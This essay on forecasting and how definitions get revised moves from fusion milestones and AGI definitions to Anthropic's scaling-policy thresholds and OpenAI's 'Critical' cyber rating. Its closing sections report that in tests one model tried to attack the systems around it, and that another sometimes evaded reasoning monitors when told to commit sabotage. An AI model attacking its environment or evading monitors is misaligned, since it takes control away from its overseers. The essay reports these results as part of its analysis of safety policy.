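Forecasts made without probabilities can also have a range of success rates, depending on how partial hits are counted. Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48 percent if partial hits count for nothing, 57 percent if they count for half, and 67 percent if they count in full. For the latest year's ten predictions, the rate ranges from 20 to 70 percent because half of them were partial hits.

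## Changing a definition openly

A forecaster who writes good criteria and applies them fairly may still find that she chose the wrong milestone. If she keeps the definition, she will be measuring something that no longer matters, but replacing it after a disappointing result can look like an attempt to avoid admitting that the forecast failed. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem in science, that of when researchers may adjust a theory whose predictions have failed.

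### Prediction or rescue

Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the earth explained stray movements by adding small extra circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths. The epicycles fitted the old observations but revealed nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers explained this by adding an unseen planet that was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, and Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, as the unseen planet did, and degenerating if they only absorb awkward evidence, as the epicycles did.

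The blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, uses this contrast to defend the ARC-AGI tests. Each new version is based on François Chollet's theory of intelligence and specifies what a machine would have to do next, such as explore a game and work out its goal. A critic with a degenerating programme, by contrast, only explains why the latest success doesn't count.

The third version passed a test of this kind at its launch, when people could solve the games and AI systems almost entirely failed. That is fairly weak support, because anyone who designs a benchmark can try existing models and keep the tasks they fail. Performance on tasks outside the benchmark would be stronger support. If the games measure the ability to learn unfamiliar things, GPT-6 Astra, which does far better at them, should also learn unfamiliar software much faster than models that scored near zero. If it doesn't,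 the new test has the same fault as the old one.

When the physicists at JET subtracted the power that was still warming their plasma, they also implicitly predicted that a steady plasma would release as much fusion power with less heating. JET's long run of 2023 had a lower gain than its 1997 record, but the operators weren't aiming for a high gain, so the run did not test the prediction.

Lakatos's contrast is hard to apply when a definition changes, because nobody knows yet whether the new predictions will come true. At that point, a judge can only check that new predictions have been made.

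### Words that people keep disputing

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that people would never stop arguing about certain terms, which he called "essentially contested concepts". His examples came from politics, art and morality. Calling something "art" usually praises it as well as describing it, so people with different values will apply the word differently even if they agree on the facts.

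Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that AGI is at least partly what Gallie called an essentially contested concept. Calling something intelligent praises it, intelligence has many components, and people revise the word's meaning as new cases come up. Gallie also required people who dispute a concept to recognise a shared example of it. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition, but predicts that better evidence about what machines can do won't end the argument by itself.

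As a demonstration, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against six families of definition using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or efficient learning. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and sceptics who reject the term refused to answer. One person chose the definitions and scored them all, so others might get different results.

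Gallie's idea explains why people will probably go on disagreeing about whether Astra is AGI. But an organisation can give a word a fixed meaning in its own forecasts even if the public never agrees on one, and OpenAI's charter contained a definition of AGI. Gallie's idea therefore doesn't excuse the company's president, Greg Brockman, for answering with a personal judgement instead.

The idea fits fusion less well. Once the National Academies defined "ignition" by comparing two measured energies, researchers could use measurements to determine whether a laser shot had reached it. People still disagree about how much ignition matters for producing electricity, and that dispute does involve values because it is partly about the purpose of fusion research.

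### False summits

gus1365199 thinks that reaching an apparent goal in AI often reveals a further one, and gives an example from a class discussion of AI companions. One student had friends known only through text, who therefore seemed much like chatbots. The comparison made the student notice that online friends had always expected to meet if one of them travelled nearby, though nobody had needed to say so.

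Chess was a false summit for Douglas Hofstadter, and he could point to the higher ground, because Deep Blue couldn't hold a conversation.

The gain above 1 that laser fusion reached in December 2022 was a different case. John Lawson had worked out in 1955 what a useful reactor would need, and physicists had known for decades that wall-plug gain, which counts all the electricity the lasers draw, was a later milestone. Critics who asked about it were not adding a new criterion, though someone who wanted electricity might have felt cheated on learning how much power the lasers used.

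The weakness of the image is that a critic could call every success a false summit and never have to say what would count as the real one.

### Four tests of a revision

One test of a changed definition is whether the reason for it was available before the result was known. Hans Moravec clearly meets this test, because he discounted board games nine years before Deep Blue's victory. The memo on NIF's 2013 shot fails it, because its author adopted an easier meaning of "scientific break-even" only after a shot had met it. Hofstadter gave his reason when the result came, which is excusable only because he had separate evidence that the machine lacked general intelligence.

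The new standard should also apply to past claims. A critic who decides that passing a Turing test shows nothing about intelligence can't keep citing earlier machines' failures on the test as proof that those machines lacked intelligence. John Holdren wants fusion experiments judged by all the electricity they draw. He applies that standard to JET and NIF, and both do badly.

One test of a changed definition is whether it binds the person who proposes it. Gary Marcus bet money on his ten tasks, so he can lose. Jensen Huang suggested replacing AGI with the question of whether AI generates "profitable tokens", but it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against him.

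Finally, the proposer should say in advance what would satisfy the new standard. When ITER's partners gave up ignition, they replaced it with a target gain of 10, which the machine may or may not reach. When the US Energy Department replaced its dates for a reactor with the aim of developing fusion as "a future energy option", nobody could tell when it had met that aim. Failing this test is the most serious fault, because nobody can apply an unstated standard to past claims or hold the proposer to it.

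### How to make the change

The planner who asked in 2027 for a fusion plant averaging 50 MW of net electricity over 90 days left out the price. Suppose that in 2031 her office decides never to buy power above $150 per megawatt-hour. A plant that charges more would meet her criteria but be useless to her, so she has a good reason to amend them. She publishes this notice:

> Version 2, dated 1 March 2031, adds the requirement that the plant sell its electricity for no more than $150 per megawatt-hour, in 2031 dollars. This office made the change because in January it set that limit on what it will pay. The office also has an interest in the change, because it signed a long contract with a gas plant in 2029 and a harder test for fusion makes that contract look wiser. Version 1 stays open, and the auditor will judge it on its original terms. Today's probabilities are 15 percent for version 1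 and 6 percent for version 2.

Because she gives both probabilities on the same day, readers can see that the nine-point difference comes from the price condition. If she had published only the new figure, they would have thought the prospects for fusion had collapsed. If a year later she gives 22 percent for version 1 and still 6 percent for version 2, readers will know that she has become more hopeful about a working plant but not about a cheap one.

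Keeping the old question open also protects her record from her own amendment. If the only successful plant charges $400 per megawatt-hour, and her probabilities never moved from those in the notice, her Brier scores are

- version 1: (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72
- version 2: (0.06 − 0)² = 0.004.

She gave a low probability to the event she was first asked about, and it happened. Someone who saw only the second score would think she had forecast almost perfectly.

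A forecasting office that changes a definition should report results under both versions until the original deadline, after which the auditor can close them together. For a measure with no deadline, such as a benchmark, the office should report enough results on both versions to connect them. Its disclosure of interest lets readers know which way to expect it to lean if it later has to interpret its own wording, but doesn't make the new version wrong.

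### When a definition triggers a duty

AI developers' safety frameworks also depend on definitions. A company promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The company also writes the definition of that level and decides whether its own model meets it. If the safeguards are expensive, the company gains from a threshold that is hard to reach or too vague to apply, whereas a company that wants to announce AGI gains from an easy one.

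Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The pledge remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). If a model in training was at least as capable as one that required a security standard Anthropic had not yet met, the company would "pause training" until it met that standard.

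Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this as a general commitment. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended to the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen".

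In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests hadn't shown clearly whether models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave an ambiguous answer.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
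- One company might be unable to meet the later requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have solved the problem by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. This is a fair point in Anthropic's favour, because quietly weakening the safeguards would have kept the pledge in name only, much as a fusion project can still claim "breakeven" by counting less of the energy it puts in.

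The blogger Zvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic "broke promises that many people relied upon" in making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, defending the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

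Karnofsky is right about the warning. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival put the world at serious risk by passing a threshold, or being about to pass one, without equivalent protection. But Anthropic didn't claim that this had happened when it announced version 3.0. It used its general power to amend the policy instead of the narrower exception it had described to readers. Anthropic wasn't shifting the goalposts, because it made the change openly and nobody who read the announcement could think the old pledge survived. Zvi's objection still stands, though, because people can't rely much on a promise that Anthropic can withdraw at any time.

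The footnote shows that the main reason for the change was available before the result, which supports Anthropic's case. The timing is less reassuring. According to its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) announced two weeks before the rewrite that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the level that version 2.2 treated as a threshold. It added that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 dropped that threshold. Crossing it probably wouldn't have forced a pause, because Anthropic had already introduced the security standard the threshold required, and a new threshold about sabotage by AI systems covers some of the same danger. Still, if Anthropic reported whether each new model crossed the old threshold, readers could see whether the change had spared the company any obligations.

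The new policy binds Anthropic less than the old one did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. Anthropic judges whether either condition holds. Earlier in 2026, the forecasters behind *AI 2027* estimated that the leading companies were at most two months apart, so the first condition may rarely apply. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this doesn't create a duty that outsiders can check.

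### What counts as twice as fast

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold has kept the idea of doubling the speed of progress through several changes of wording. (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in its April version warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input needn't produce twice the progress.)

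| Version | What must double, and compared with what |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | One year's growth in the effective computing power used to train the best model equals two average years from 2018 to 2024, or roughly a thousandfold |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Progress is twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation, and the trend could lead to further acceleration |
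| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress is also twice the fastest extended rate observed without such help, and further acceleration seems likely |

Since April, a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The thousandfold figure came from three estimates of average yearly gains: 4.2 times from computing power, 2.8 times from more efficient algorithms and 3 times from improvements after the main training. Multiplied together, they give about 35 for one year and 1,200 for two, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. An outsider could at least have attempted that calculation. The April version compared progress with what would have happened without AI, which even Howard's clairvoyant could not observe. The July version added a comparison with the fastest observed rate, which people can again measure.

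But July's change can also turn a yes into a no. Suppose that before AI contributed much to research, AI abilities improved by a steady 10 points a year on some index. Money and chips then become scarcer, and Anthropic estimates that without help from AI the rate would have fallen to 4. With that help it stays at 10. The April test compares

10 ÷ 4 = 2.5,

which is more than double. The July test also compares

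10 ÷ 10 = 1,

which is not. Anthropic explains in its changelog that it wouldn't count this case as a crossing, because progress might simply continue at a steady rate, and the threshold is meant to detect the onset of AI dramatically accelerating its own development. It admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

The changelog gives a version number, a date and a sensible reason, but two steps of a good amendment are missing. It doesn't include an estimate of how fast progress was in July under either wording, and Anthropic doesn't promise to keep reporting the April result. Both would be useful now. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its past pace, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If METR's comparison is close to Anthropic's own, the verdict could depend on the wording.

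The threshold also helps determine when Anthropic must obtain an external review of its risk report. Review is compulsory if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, so a stricter threshold postpones it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, has been able to request a review earlier, which partly makes up for the delay. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the company's board approves them. Aguilera Briones says a definition's users should ask who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result, who verifies it and who may revise it, and for this threshold the answer to most of these questions is Anthropic.

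### "High" and "Critical" at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, ranks dangerous abilities by level. In February 2026 the company began treating a model as "High" in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

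- without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it declared the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), using the same two conditions. OpenAI had therefore restated the standard while it was still uncertain whether Astra met it, and then applied the standard to a product it wanted to sell.

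OpenAI had discretion in rating Astra "Critical." The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that it had seen the answers in training. OpenAI then built a newer test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Astra found two unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system aren't "many" systems. It chose the more cautious rating, although "Critical" also advertises how capable the model is.

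OpenAI's plain-language summary is slightly looser than its definition. The definition requires exploits "without human intervention", while the summary describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed occasional guidance would fit the summary but not the definition, so a forecast of the next Critical model would be more precise if it quoted the definition.

In the weeks before the declaration, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the possible Critical finding and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for urgent work on monitoring and containment. Despite the declaration, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, restricting its most advanced cyber abilities, because it believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize"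 the risk of severe harm. The decision depended mainly on that judgment. OpenAI had defined in advance what makes a model dangerous, but in these announcements it didn't give a score that would make the safeguards sufficient.

In OpenAI's published tests of attempts to get around cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated evaluation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would have held Astra back if it had refused only 85 percent of requests.

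OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) contains the best argument for setting such a number in advance. One safeguard is software that reads the model's written reasoning and stops suspicious actions. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI disclosed this on the day of the release and judged Astra better behaved overall. Before OpenAI tests its next Critical model, it could publish the refusal rate and the rate of undetected sabotage that would stop a release.
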